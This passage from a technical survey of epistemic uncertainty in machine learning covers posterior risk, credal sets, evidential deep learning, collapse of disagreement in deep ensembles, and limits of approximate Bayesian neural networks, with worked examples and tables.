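The error view has a problem with lucky guesses. Suppose a town has no weather records and two theories are equally plausible. Theory A puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.9, and theory B puts it at 0.3. A predictor picks 0.9 for no good reason. If theory A happens to be true, the excess risk is zero, and the error view treats the predictor as if it knew the true chance of rain. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, object that the predictor cannot know it guessed right, so a lack of data should still count as uncertainty.

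Their solution is to average the predictor's risk over all the functions that remain plausible given the sample. The weights come from a *reference posterior*, which is the result of exact Bayesian updating with the correct prior and noise model. It does not depend on the predictor's own beliefs. The average is the *posterior risk*, and it has three terms:

posterior risk = expected Bayes error + spread of plausible functions + deployment gap.

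With squared error, the aleatoric part is the expected Bayes error, which is the average noise variance under the plausible functions. The other two terms, the spread and the *deployment gap*, make up the epistemic part. The spread is the variance of the plausible functions' predictions. The deployment gap is the squared distance between the average of those predictions and the predictor's actual forecast.

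For the town without records, the average of the plausible forecasts is 0.6:

| Squared error | Predictor says 0.9 | Predictor says 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Excess risk if theory A is true | 0 | 0.09 |
| Excess risk if theory B is true | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Expected Bayes error | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Spread of plausible functions | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Deployment gap | 0.09 | 0 |
| Posterior risk | 0.33 | 0.24 |

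The guess of 0.9 now has an epistemic uncertainty of 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, whichever theory is true. This is the average of 0 and 0.36, and twice the epistemic uncertainty of the forecast of 0.6.

The definition includes the Bayesian view and the plain error view as special cases. If the predictor updates exactly from the correct prior, the deployment gap is zero and only the Bayesian spread remains. If the data leave only one plausible function, the spread is zero and the gap is the ordinary excess risk.

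Posterior risk depends only on the sample the learner actually has, whereas the averages that Jiménez and colleagues use run over all the training sets it might have received. Suppose nine in ten possible training sets include records from the town, and the learner has one that does not. The average error over training sets may be small even though this learner knows nothing about the town.

A defender of the plain error view can reply by distinguishing a quantity from an estimate of it. Paplhám and colleagues keep the actual excess risk as the target and judge methods by how well they identify it. On this view, the lucky predictor's error is zero, but nobody without data should estimate it at zero. The best available estimate is 0.18, which is too high if theory A is true and too low if theory B is. The defender therefore accepts Wizgall and colleagues' number as an estimate of epistemic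 uncertainty, but not as its definition.

Both quantities are hard to compute for real data. Computing the actual excess risk requires the true probabilities, which Paplhám and colleagues approximate by using images that many people have labelled. Computing posterior risk requires the correct prior over functions, so Wizgall and colleagues built a benchmark with artificial outcomes generated from priors they had chosen. DEUP was among the weakest methods on that benchmark. Outside such a benchmark, two people who choose different priors will calculate different posterior risks for the same predictor and the same data.

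## The imprecise-probability view: ignorance needs more than one distribution

Posterior risk, like every Bayesian measure, requires a prior. Someone with no information might choose a flat prior, which treats all possibilities as equally likely. Defenders of the imprecise-probability view object that "equally likely" is already a claim about the world, which someone with no information has no grounds for making.

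If a coin's chance of heads, θ, is completely unknown, a flat prior on θ gives a 50% probability that θ is below 0.5. The chance of two heads in a row is θ², and somebody who knows nothing about θ knows nothing about θ² either. But a flat prior on θ² gives only a 25% probability that θ² is below 0.25, which is the same event as θ being below 0.5. The probability of heads on the next toss also changes, from 1/2 with the flat prior on θ to 2/3 with the flat prior on θ².

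### Sets of priors

The proposed remedy is to keep every reasonable prior and put no weights on them. The resulting set of probability distributions is called a *credal set*. The philosopher Isaac Levi developed the idea, and the statistician Peter Walley gave it a full theory in a 1991 book. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* that a set only requires sorting candidate distributions into plausible and implausible, whereas putting a single distribution over them requires further assumptions.

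The *lower probability* of an event is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, and the *upper probability* is the largest. The difference between them measures epistemic uncertainty. To learn from data, the forecaster applies Bayes' rule to each prior separately.

Suppose the forecaster keeps three priors, one flat on θ, one flat on θ², and one flat on (1 − θ)², the chance of two tails in a row. Each prior acts like a few imaginary tosses. The prior flat on θ² counts as two heads and one tail, so after seven real heads in ten tosses it gives a forecast of (7 + 2) / (10 + 3) = 0.692.

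| Prior is flat on | Forecast of heads before any toss | After 7 heads in 10 | After 70 heads in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.696 |
| θ² | 0.667 | 0.692 | 0.699 |
| (1 − θ)² | 0.333 | 0.615 | 0.689 |
| Width of interval | 0.333 | 0.077 | 0.010 |

The width falls as the data accumulate, as a measure of ignorance should. But it measures only the effect of the choice of prior. After ten tosses, the posterior from the prior that is flat on θ still has a standard deviation of 0.13, so the forecaster knows much less about the coin than a width of 0.077 suggests.

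These three priors already exclude many forecasts before the first toss, since none of them gives heads a probability below 1/3. Walley's model includes every prior worth a fixed number s of imaginary tosses, in any mix of heads and tails. With s = 2, the interval after h heads in n tosses runs from h / (n + 2) to (h + 2) / (n + 2). Before any tosses it runs from 0 to 1, and seven heads in ten tosses narrow it to between 0.583 and 0.75. Walley interpreted these limits as prices. The forecaster would pay up to 58 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the next toss lands heads, would sell one for 75 cents or more, and would do neither at prices in between.

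### The Bayesian replies

A Bayesian can point out that a second-order distribution already separates a coin known to be fair, where it is concentrated at 0.5, from an unknown coin, where it is flat. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, add that a coin has only one true chance of heads, so a flat distribution over that chance must describe someone's knowledge rather than the coin. In the earlier example of a factory that makes coins of every bias, however, a flat distribution can describe known frequencies.

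Another reply is to put weights on the priors too. If the three priors in the table start with equal weights, seven heads in ten tosses raise the weight of the prior that is flat on θ² to 4/9 and lower the weight of the one that is flat on (1 − θ)² to 2/9. The credal set does not use this evidence to favor any of the three. But the equally weighted average of these priors is the flat prior on θ, so this hierarchical model gives the same forecast, 0.667, as that prior alone. To show the effect of the prior, a Bayesian can list the separate forecasts, as in a sensitivity analysis. In a problem this simple, that gives the same interval as the credal set.

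Credal sets can also be too wide to be useful. If the set includes priors of every strength, the interval stays at 0 to 1 however many tosses the forecaster sees. After seven heads in ten tosses, for example, a prior equivalent to a million imaginary tails still forecasts almost no chance of heads, while one equivalent to a million imaginary heads forecasts near certainty. Walley's model avoids this by fixing s, but the choice of s is an assumption much like the choice of a prior. With s = 10 in place of 2, the interval after those ten tosses is 0.35 to 0.85. That interval doesn't settle whether to bet on heads at even odds, so its user also needs a decision rule.

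The strangest objection is *dilation*, in which new information widens the interval whatever that information turns out to be. Recall the hallway lamp that is on whenever its two switches point the same way. Suppose a fair coin sets the near switch and a stranger with unknown habits sets the far one, so the probability q that the far switch is up could be anything from 0 to 1. An observer who sees neither switch gives exactly 50% to the near switch being up. If the observer learns that the lamp is on, the switches must match, so the probability that the near switch is up becomes q. If the lamp is off, the probability becomes 1 − q, which has the same range. The observer therefore knows in advance that looking at the lamp will widen the forecast from exactly 50% to the whole interval from 0 to 1.

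A Bayesian with a flat prior on q would stay at 50% in both cases. Defenders of credal sets can answer that the lamp makes the forecast depend on the stranger's habits, and that the wide interval correctly reflects this. That is a fair description, but it leaves a problem for anyone who uses interval width to decide what to investigate. Relevant data can be certain to widen a credal interval, whereas they never increase a Bayesian's uncertainty about a question, measured by entropy, on average.

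### Credal sets in neural networks

Fabio Cuzzolin of Oxford Brookes University and his colleagues have tried to build these ideas into neural networks under the name "epistemic AI". Their simplest method, the *credal wrapper*, takes an ordinary deep ensemble and records the lowest and highest probability that any network gives to each class. If three networks give dry, rain and snow the probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), the intervals are 0.4–0.6 for dry, 0.2–0.4 for rain and 0.1–0.3 for snow. The credal set contains every forecast within these intervals, including some, such as (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), that no weighted average of the networks' forecasts would produce.

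To get a single forecast, the wrapper sets each class's probability the same fraction of the way from its lower to its upper limit, choosing the fraction so that the probabilities add up to one. *Credal Wrapper for Uncertainty Modelling in Sparse Geological Data* (2026) contrasts the wrapper with credal deep ensembles, whose networks learn to predict the limits directly. The wrapper inherits its ensemble's weaknesses, and *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) points out that its intervals reflect only the disagreement that comes from different random starts.

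*Random-set networks* assign probability to sets of classes as well as to single ones. Manchingal (2025), in *Epistemic Deep Learning*, a thesis from Cuzzolin's group, illustrates random sets with a die whose faces 1 and 2 are hidden. If a third of the throws land on a hidden face, the set {1, 2} receives probability 1/3, and the observer has no basis for dividing it between them. The lower probability of a 1 is therefore 0 and the upper probability is 1/3. A *belief function* gives the lower probability of every event. An earlier paper, also titled *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2022), explains that ordinary probability is the special case in which only single outcomes receive probability.

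Ten classes form 1,024 possible sets, so a random-set network scores only the single classes and a small selection of larger sets, for example 20 groups of classes that look alike. In training, the target score is 1 for every set that contains the true class and 0 for the others. Suppose the network gives a photograph 0.5 for "cat", 0.2 for "dog" and 1 for "cat or dog". The single classes account for 0.7, and the remaining 0.3 could belong to either, so the probability of a cat is between 0.5 and 0.8.

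Manchingal reports that such networks detect *out-of-distribution inputs* (inputs unlike the training data) better than traditional methods. According to *Random-Set Neural Networks (RS-NN)* (2023), the width of the interval also depends less on the network's confidence in its top class than entropy does. But the training target leaves the meaning of the width unclear. A network that learned the true frequency of every set would give "cat or dog" exactly the sum of its scores for "cat" and "dog", with nothing left over for the pair itself. The interval has width only because the network's scores don't add up this way, and the target doesn't specify how large the difference should be when data are scarce.

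Wang and colleagues tested whether sets work better than distributions by building both from the same predictions, which came from six kinds of ensemble and Bayesian network. They treated the predictions either as equally weighted theories or as a credal set, and applied three measures of epistemic uncertainty to each. Neither representation was better overall. The differences were tiny when the task was to abstain on likely mistakes. They were larger when the task was to pick out pictures of house numbers using networks trained to classify photographs of animals and vehicles. The best credal measure gave a randomly chosen house number a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar photograph 83% of the time, compared with 82% for the best measure for distributions and 77% for mutual information.

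The choice of measure mattered at least as much as the choice between sets and distributions. A popular credal measure, which subtracts the lowest entropy in the set from the highest, reached only 78%. It is flawed because it assigns one bit to both the intervals 0–0.5 and 0–1, although the second is twice as wide. For yes-or-no questions, the best credal measure, the *generalized Hartley measure*, equals the width of the interval. With more classes, it requires a calculation over every subset of the classes, and 20 classes have over a million subsets.

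The November 2026 benchmark in *probly* supports the same conclusion. Credal methods and second-order distributions were both among the best at abstaining and at detecting unfamiliar images. *probly* also checked how often the credal set contained the actual distribution of labels for photographs that many people had labelled. Methods whose sets contained it more often had larger sets, so their predictions were less precise.

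Good results from a credal method can be hard to attribute to the set itself. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026) attach five small predictors to one language model and take the lowest and highest of their answers as an interval. A separate output learns to predict how often human annotators disagree or cannot tell. On restaurant reviews, that output had a correlation of 0.74 with the annotators' uncertainty, compared with 0.35 for a deep ensemble's noise estimate. The ensemble had not learned from the annotators' disagreements, so the improvement probably comes from the extra labels. The method's epistemic score is the variance of the five answers rather than the width of the interval. Its correlation with errors was 0.25, compared with 0.20 for the ensemble.

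### Evidential deep learning

In *evidential deep learning*, a single network outputs a second-order distribution. For a yes-or-no question, it outputs two positive numbers, a and b, which define a *beta distribution* over the chance of "yes". The forecast is a / (a + b), and the distribution gets narrower as a + b grows. The pairs (2, 2) and (200, 200) both give a forecast of 50%, but the second represents far more certainty about it. The method is attractive because it needs one network and one pass, while an ensemble needs several of each.

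An evidential network outputs one distribution over the possible probabilities of "yes", so it does not produce a credal set. Researchers often group the two because evidential methods borrow the language of belief functions. Starting from a flat prior, seven heads and three tails give a Beta distribution with a = 8 and b = 4. The usual evidential measure of ignorance, *vacuity*, is the number of classes divided by a + b, or 2/12. That is also the width of Walley's interval for the same tosses with s = 2. In the coin example, a and b come from counting tosses, but an evidential network has to learn them by minimizing a loss, and Bengs and colleagues show why this goes wrong.

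A common loss draws a chance of "yes" from the network's distribution, computes the squared error against the observed label, and averages over the draws. If the distribution has mean m and variance v, the average for a label y is

(y − m)² + v.

Any spread adds to the loss, so the best distribution has no spread. After seven heads in ten tosses, a network trained this way would put all its probability on 0.7 as the chance of heads. The argument extends to the logarithmic penalty and every other convex loss.

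Developers prevent this collapse with *regularization*, here a second term that penalizes the network, with strength λ, for moving away from a flat distribution. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact output of a perfectly trained network under a logarithmic loss. If the true chance of "yes" is p, the network outputs a = 1 + p/λ and b = 1 + (1 − p)/λ. For a fair coin with λ = 0.1, this gives (6, 6), with a standard deviation of 0.14. With λ = 0.01, it gives (51, 51), with a standard deviation of 0.05. The formula doesn't include the number of observations, so the network behaves as if it had been trained on 1/λ tosses, however many it was actually trained on.

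This happens because the penalty applies to every training example, whereas a Bayesian prior counts once for the whole data set. Making λ smaller as the data grow would fix the coin example, but Bengs and colleagues object that the developer would then be setting the uncertainty by hand. For a real network, it is also unclear how many training examples are relevant to a given input.

Shen and colleagues found that two proofs by Bengs and colleagues take the entropy of a distribution concentrated on one point to be zero, when it is minus infinity. As a result, one theorem, about very small values of λ, fails. Another theorem said that uncertainty does not vanish with unlimited data if λ is too large, but this is true for every positive λ.

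The simulations by Bengs and colleagues also need careful interpretation. Their results depend strongly on λ. For ten tosses of a fair coin, the entropy of the fitted distribution ranged from 0 to 9.96 bits as λ rose from 0 to 10, and a completely flat distribution has 9.97 bits. But the entropy also fell as the number of tosses grew, and it was the same for λ = 1 with 100 tosses as for λ = 10 with 1,000. This happens when the penalty is counted only once, so the simulations make evidential learning look better than the theory does. The experiments by Shen and colleagues on real images are better evidence, because accuracy rose as the training set grew but the epistemic estimates stayed almost constant.

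In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) compared evidential networks with a target, the spread of forecasts from ordinary networks each trained on a fresh sample of the same size. They describe regularization as an "uncertainty budget" because λ fixes the total uncertainty over the training examples, and training can only change how that total is divided among them. They found the target for a simple yes-or-no problem with up to 1,000 examples by training 100 ordinary networks. The evidential networks missed it by a wide margin at every value of λ tested.

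Some evidential methods average the forecast before computing the loss. The pairs (2, 2) and (200, 200) then have the same loss, so minimizing it can lead to either one. When Jürgens and colleagues trained 40 such networks on the same 1,000 examples without regularization, the values of a and b varied widely across networks.

*On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) argues that no loss computed from single outcomes seems able to reward an honest second-order distribution, so a prior is necessary. Shen and colleagues reply that this covers only one form of loss, and that a network can learn a second-order distribution if someone first constructs a sensible target for it. Data with two labels per input, such as Johnson and colleagues used, also avoid the problem because they contain information about the spread of the true probabilities.

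Defenders of evidential learning now mostly make weaker claims for it. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes high uncertainty far from the training data as an intended effect of the prior and the penalty. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which models clicks on search results, accepts the critique and treats the estimates as a useful heuristic. Jürgens and colleagues concede that the estimates may still rank inputs correctly, which is all that detecting unfamiliar inputs requires. Even this defence looks weak after the *probly* benchmark, where the two evidential methods were worse than a single ordinary network at abstaining and among the worst at detecting unfamiliar images.

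Shen and colleagues got better results by training several networks on different random subsets of the data, then training one evidential network to reproduce the spread of those networks' forecasts. The evidential network still needs only one pass to make a prediction, but this method requires training the ensemble first, and any ignorance not reflected in the ensemble's disagreement will also be missing from the evidential network's output.

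## Do deep ensembles detect what they have not learned?

Several of the methods described so far, from credal wrappers to distilled evidential networks, use a deep ensemble to estimate epistemic uncertainty. They work only if the separately trained networks learn a range of the explanations that the data allow. Suppose two rules fit the training data equally well. If some networks learn one rule and some the other, their predictions will differ wherever the rules do. But if every network learns the same rule, the estimated epistemic uncertainty will be close to zero, even though the data fit the other rule equally well.

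### The case for ensembles, 2017 to 2020

Early evidence favoured ensembles. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, recount that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found ensembles well calibrated, and that later comparisons found them less overconfident than other methods on data unlike the training set. The usual explanation was that networks with different random starts learn different functions, which the training data force to agree on familiar inputs but which can disagree elsewhere. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, gives the Bayesian version of the argument, in which random starts and the randomness of training make the networks differ, and the usual penalty on large weights acts like a prior, so the trained networks resemble samples from a posterior.

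According to *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024), Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that five networks clearly beat one and that using more than ten added little. This is roughly as expected, because the variance among S networks is on average (S − 1)/S of the variance among all the networks that the same training could produce, or 80% for five networks and 90% for ten. Adding more networks measures this spread more precisely, but it cannot reveal an explanation that the training never reaches.

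### Collapse in larger networks

If a model gains parameters but no data, more settings of its parameters should fit the data, so its epistemic uncertainty should rise. *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (Fellaji and Pennerath, 2024) reported the opposite in two common approximations to Bayesian neural networks, ensembles of ten and Monte Carlo dropout. Fellaji and Pennerath trained simple networks on handwritten digits and on small photographs of animals and vehicles, varying the width of the networks and the number of training images. On digits, mutual information, the measure of epistemic uncertainty, fell as the networks got wider. On photographs, it was low for wide networks with few training images, where it should have been highest. The wide networks did not lose accuracy.

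This "hole" also affected the detection of unfamiliar images. Networks trained on the photographs should have been more uncertain about pictures of house numbers than about new photographs. But wide networks trained on little data were less uncertain about the house numbers. Unexpectedly, so were narrow networks trained on a lot of data. In both cases, a detector based on epistemic uncertainty did worse than chance. The detector worked well for wide networks trained on plenty of data, the more common situation in practice.

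Fellaji and Pennerath did not establish what causes the hole. They trained every network for the same number of passes over its training set, so networks given fewer images also took fewer training steps. Too little training may therefore explain part of the hole.

Kirsch, who first noticed the collapse in 2021, suggests that a wide network is already a kind of ensemble. Each layer sums the outputs of many units, and many image networks average over regions of the picture before producing an output. If that output is in effect an average over many internal sub-models, an ensemble of wide networks is an ensemble of ensembles.

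### Why averaging hides disagreement

Suppose half of all sub-models give rain a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.3, like the two rain theories, and each member of an ensemble outputs the average of M independent sub-models. The variance of such an average is the variance of a single sub-model's forecast divided by M:

| Sub-models per member | Variance between members (epistemic) | Average variance within members (aleatoric) | Total |
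|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.045 | 0.195 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.009 | 0.231 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.0009 | 0.2391 | 0.24 |

The ensemble's forecast is 0.6 in every row, and no one knows more about the rain in one row than in another. But a member's output does not show the disagreement inside that member, so the calculation counts that disagreement as noise.

The same thing happens with entropy, because of the chain rule for mutual information:

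disagreement among all sub-models = disagreement between members + average disagreement within members.

With one sub-model per member, all 0.296 bits lie between members. With two, half of the members contain one sub-model of each kind and half contain two of the same kind, so 0.148 bits lie between members and 0.148 within them. As M grows, every member's output approaches 0.6, so the disagreement between members approaches zero.

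The collapse is complete only if the sub-models inside a network are independent. Each network is trained as a whole, so its sub-models may resemble one another more than they resemble those of other networks. If the correlation between sub-models in the same network is ρ, the variance between ensemble members is 0.09 × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/M]. With ρ = 0.1, this variance never falls below 0.009, however wide the network is.

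Kirsch demonstrated the effect with explicit ensembles before looking for it inside single networks. In one experiment, he divided 24 image classifiers into groups of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 or 12 and treated each group's average forecast as one ensemble member. The overall average stayed the same, but larger groups disagreed less, and their disagreement became gradually worse at identifying unfamiliar images. In another experiment, small networks learned a curve from only four points. Larger groups agreed more closely even between the points, where they had no data.

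For single networks, Kirsch repeated Fellaji and Pennerath's experiment on digits with ensembles of ten. The table shows how much higher mutual information was on pictures of clothing than on digits, and how often a randomly chosen clothing picture scored higher than a randomly chosen digit:

| Width | Extra mutual information on clothing | Clothing scored higher, by mutual information | Clothing scored higher, by total entropy |
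|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 0.188 | 82.4% | 83.3% |
| ×8 | 0.144 | 84.2% | 84.7% |
| ×32 | 0.099 | 84.7% | 85.1% |
| ×128 | 0.100 | 84.8% | 85.1% |

The difference in mutual information nearly halved, but detection improved slightly. The collapse here shrank the estimate without worsening its ranking of inputs. An alarm set at a fixed level of epistemic uncertainty would therefore miss more unfamiliar inputs with a wide network, though investigating the most uncertain tenth of inputs would not. Total entropy detected unfamiliar inputs better than mutual information at every width, so separating the two kinds of uncertainty did not help here either.

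### Recovering disagreement from one network

If a large network contains sub-models, it should be possible to extract them. Kirsch searched a digit classifier of 64 times the base width for ten sub-networks, each keeping only some rows and columns of the weight matrices. The search did not change the weights, and it rewarded sub-networks for classifying digits correctly and for differing in which weights they kept. The ten sub-networks disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained networks of the same width.

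This could save a lot of training, but it is weak evidence for the hypothesis. The separately trained networks were wide too, so their disagreement had already collapsed. The search also rewarded sub-networks for being different, so it may have created some of the disagreement it found. And the extracted ensemble's total entropy was worse at detecting clothing than the original network's.

Kirsch then tried four large pretrained image classifiers, including the vision transformer MaxViT. Removing the step that averages over the picture gives a separate prediction for each region, with up to 49 regions for the three other networks and 256 for MaxViT. Disagreement among these predictions is the epistemic estimate. For the three other networks, using this estimate to choose which images to classify gave better accuracy overall than using the original network's entropy, but calibration was worse.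 After a standard rescaling of the networks' confidence, the advantage remained only among the least uncertain images. MaxViT needed a modified measure that gave some regions more weight. Regions may also disagree because only one of them contains the object, which has little to do with competing explanations. Kirsch says the results fit the hypothesis of hidden ensembles but do not prove it.

### One larger network in place of an ensemble

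If averaging happens inside large networks, a single large network might do whatever an ensemble does. Abe and colleagues tested this on image classifiers. Like earlier researchers, they found more disagreement on shifted images, such as photographs from another source, than on familiar ones. But when they compared familiar and shifted images on which the individual networks were, on average, equally uncertain, disagreement was nearly the same for both. Disagreement rose on shifted images because the individual networks were more uncertain, so it added little information beyond their own uncertainty. Exact Bayesian inference on a simple problem, by contrast, produced more disagreement on unfamiliar inputs even when average uncertainty was matched in the same way.

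They also compared an ensemble of four networks with a single network of similar design but four times as wide. The two had the same average squared error, and both improved on a single small network for mostly the same images. Their improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on shifted ones. Abe and colleagues conclude that disagreement shows where a larger model would do better, and they found ensembles no more robust to shifted data than a sufficiently good single network. All the shifted images belonged to classes the networks had been trained on, so the experiments are weaker evidence about objects of an entirely new kind.

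In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) proved a similar result for simplified networks that keep a random first layer fixed and train only the last. If such networks have more random features than data points, the average prediction of infinitely many of them equals the prediction of one infinitely wide network. The variance among their predictions is therefore the expected squared difference between the prediction of one of them and that of the infinitely wide network.

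In a special case with normally distributed features, this variance does have a Bayesian meaning. For D features and N data points, the variance at input x is

V(x) = B(x) · C / (D − N − 1),

where B(x) is the posterior variance of the matching Gaussian process and C depends only on the training data. The ensemble then ranks inputs exactly as the Bayesian model does, but the size of its estimate depends on the width. With six data points, going from 200 to 2,000 features makes the factor 1 / (D − N − 1) about ten times smaller, although the data are the same and B(x) has not changed. With more realistic features the ranking can be wrong too. In a simulation with six data points and 200 features, the ensemble's variance and the Bayesian variance had clearly different shapes.

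### Shared blind spots

Networks of any size can agree on a wrong answer. Suppose that in a hospital's training data, every X-ray of a broken bone came from a portable scanner that prints a small mark in the corner. A network can fit the data by detecting either the break or the mark. If the mark is easier to learn, all five networks in an ensemble will probably rely on it. If they do, they will all confidently predict a fracture when shown a healthy bone from the portable scanner. Different random starts do not help, because the networks share the architecture, data and training method that make the mark easier to learn.

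For squared error, the size of the blind spot follows from a simple identity:

average excess risk of the members = disagreement + excess risk of their averaged forecast.

In the earlier temperature example, the forecasts of 17 and 19 degrees have an average excess risk of 17, but their disagreement accounts for only 1 of that. Jiménez and colleagues found that networks may include the kind of error behind the other 16 in their noise estimates.

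The design of a network can also make the members of an ensemble agree. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) studied graph neural networks, which process data such as molecules or social networks by repeatedly mixing the information at each point with that of its neighbours. The ensemble members had different weights but computed nearly the same function, even when the networks were of standard size. The smoothing from this mixing limited how much they could disagree.

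*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) provides the most direct measurements for language models. It applies a version of the identity for logarithmic loss to models of many sizes on web text from August 2026. Both disagreement and shared error shrank as the models grew, but shared error shrank faster. In one family of models that differed only in their random seeds, a tenfold increase in size cut disagreement by about 31% and shared error by about 42%. Disagreement therefore made up a growing share of the total excess loss.

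The collapse in disagreement is reasonable if larger models know more, and these models did predict text better as they grew. It is a fault when disagreement falls and the error does not. The exact shares are uncertain because the excess loss depends on how predictable text is, which nobody knows. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also found similar trends when they compared each model with a stronger reference model, but this method cannot detect mistakes that both models make.

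### Attempts at repair

The most obvious remedy is to reward networks for disagreeing. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, tried four ways of doing this as part of a study of nearly 600 ensembles. Rewarding disagreement improved 73% of the ensembles of small networks but made 61% of the ensembles of large networks worse. Large networks are usually confident and right, and networks that all give the right answer can only disagree if some of them become less sure of it. If two networks both give the correct class a probability of 0.98, the penalty for their average prediction is 0.03 bits. If one of them drops to 0.70, the penalty rises to 0.25 bits. Most of the images on which the reward increased disagreement would have been classified correctly by an ordinary ensemble, so the extra disagreement was also a poor warning of mistakes.

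Varying the architecture does less damage. Among ensembles whose members were equally good, those with mixed architectures did slightly better than those with a single architecture. The advantage shrank as the members improved, because the best architectures made similar predictions. Using better networks helped far more. In their earlier paper, Abe and colleagues found that mixed ensembles were no more robust to shifted images than single networks of the same accuracy. Networks with different architectures trained on the same X-rays could still all learn to rely on the mark.

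*Randomized priors* give each network a different random function that training cannot change. The network's forecast is the sum of this function and a trained part. If the random functions of two networks give 3 and −2 at a training point whose target is 20, the trained parts learn to output 17 and 22 there. Far from the data, the trained parts have not learned to cancel the random functions, so the forecasts can differ. This kind of approach has theoretical support. Young proves that the disagreement of ordinary ensembles depends on random initialization and training settings, and notes that ensembles become posterior samples if their initial values come from the prior and training is anchored to those values. The quality of the estimate then depends on the prior, and the ensemble may still miss the true explanation if none of the random functions resembles it.

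*Distance-preserving features* address a different failure, in which a network maps unlike inputs to nearly the same internal representation. Constraints on the layers keep such inputs apart, so distance from the training data can indicate ignorance. This may detect a new kind of object, but it would not help with the X-ray of the healthy bone, which looks much like the training images even though the two rules disagree about it.

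*Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (Christensen, Dahl and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 combinations of methods for outlining tumours and other structures in medical images. On altered or unfamiliar scans, the epistemic estimate was less than a fifth of the aleatoric one for every method that modelled both. Enlarging the epistemic estimate by a constant factor before adding the two did not improve the results. Ensembles of five networks still performed best overall and collapsed less than dropout, so their weaknesses are no reason to prefer dropout, which takes less compute.

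Cost is the main obstacle to a real ensemble of large language models. Developers can save money by training one model most of the way, then finishing several copies on differently ordered data. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that the later the copies separate, the less they disagree. They expect the same problem in LoRA ensembles, in which each member adds small trainable parts to the same finished model.

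### An experiment that would settle the question

Ordinary text cannot settle whether ensembles of current models detect their own ignorance, because nobody knows the true probabilities of the next word. Researchers could get around this by adding invented material to the training data and training several models of each size from separate random starts. The material would need to include:

- questions whose answers are random, with known frequencies and many examples,
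- questions on invented subjects whose answers the researchers leave out of the training data, and
- tasks in which two different rules fit every training example.

The models in a good ensemble would agree on the frequencies of the random answers and disagree about the missing ones, even when each model was equally uncertain about both. On the tasks with two rules, some models would follow one rule and some the other. If disagreement about the missing answers fell as the models grew but their error did not, that would confirm the collapse. All the models choosing the same rule would confirm a shared blind spot. Comparing the ensemble with a single larger model given the same data would show whether the ensemble added anything.

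Training the largest models many times would be extremely expensive, so researchers would probably have to run the experiment at several smaller sizes and extrapolate. Copies of one partly trained model would be a poor substitute, because that model may have learned one of the two rules before it was copied.

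## Do Bayesian neural networks do better?

All the members of an ensemble may learn the same rule. A Bayesian neural network should in principle avoid this problem, because a posterior over weights keeps every setting that fits the data, so two rules that fit the hospital's X-rays should both remain. In practice, such networks can fail because the approximation to the posterior is poor, because the prior is poor, or because the exact Bayesian average itself predicts badly on inputs unlike the training data. More computing power helps only with the approximation.

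### Confidence in the gaps

Suppose the training data lie in two clusters and a network has to make a prediction halfway between them. Many curves pass through both clusters but differ in the gap, so epistemic uncertainty should be higher there. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) proved in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that two popular approximations, Monte Carlo dropout and variational inference with independent weights, cannot represent this increase in standard networks with one hidden layer.

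With dropout, the variance at a point between two others is never more than the larger of the variances at those two points. With independent weights, it is never more than the sum of those two variances, but this bound holds only on certain lines, such as those through the origin. If two clusters are on opposite sides of the origin and equally far from it, and the variance is 0.01 at each, then the variance halfway between them is at most 0.01 with dropout and 0.02 with independent weights, however wide the gap.

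The proof for dropout is short. The variance of the network's output at input x is

V(x) = Var(b) + Σ Var(wᵢ) · aᵢ(x)²,

where aᵢ(x) is the output of unit i, wᵢ is the weight on that unit and b is a constant that the network adds at the end. Each unit outputs zero up to a threshold and then rises in a straight line, so its square is flat and then curves upward. A sum of such curves cannot have a hump in the middle. If the weights were correlated, the formula would have extra terms, some of them negative, which could lower the variance near the data and leave it high in the gap. Neither method allows such correlations in the last layer, so a better prior or training algorithm would not help.

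Exact inference does not have this problem. Foong and colleagues ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) on a network with 50 hidden units and compared it with the network's infinite-width limit, a Gaussian process for which exact inference is possible. The HMC and Gaussian process results agreed closely, and both were much less certain in the gap than near the data, whereas the two approximations were as confident in the gap as at the clusters.

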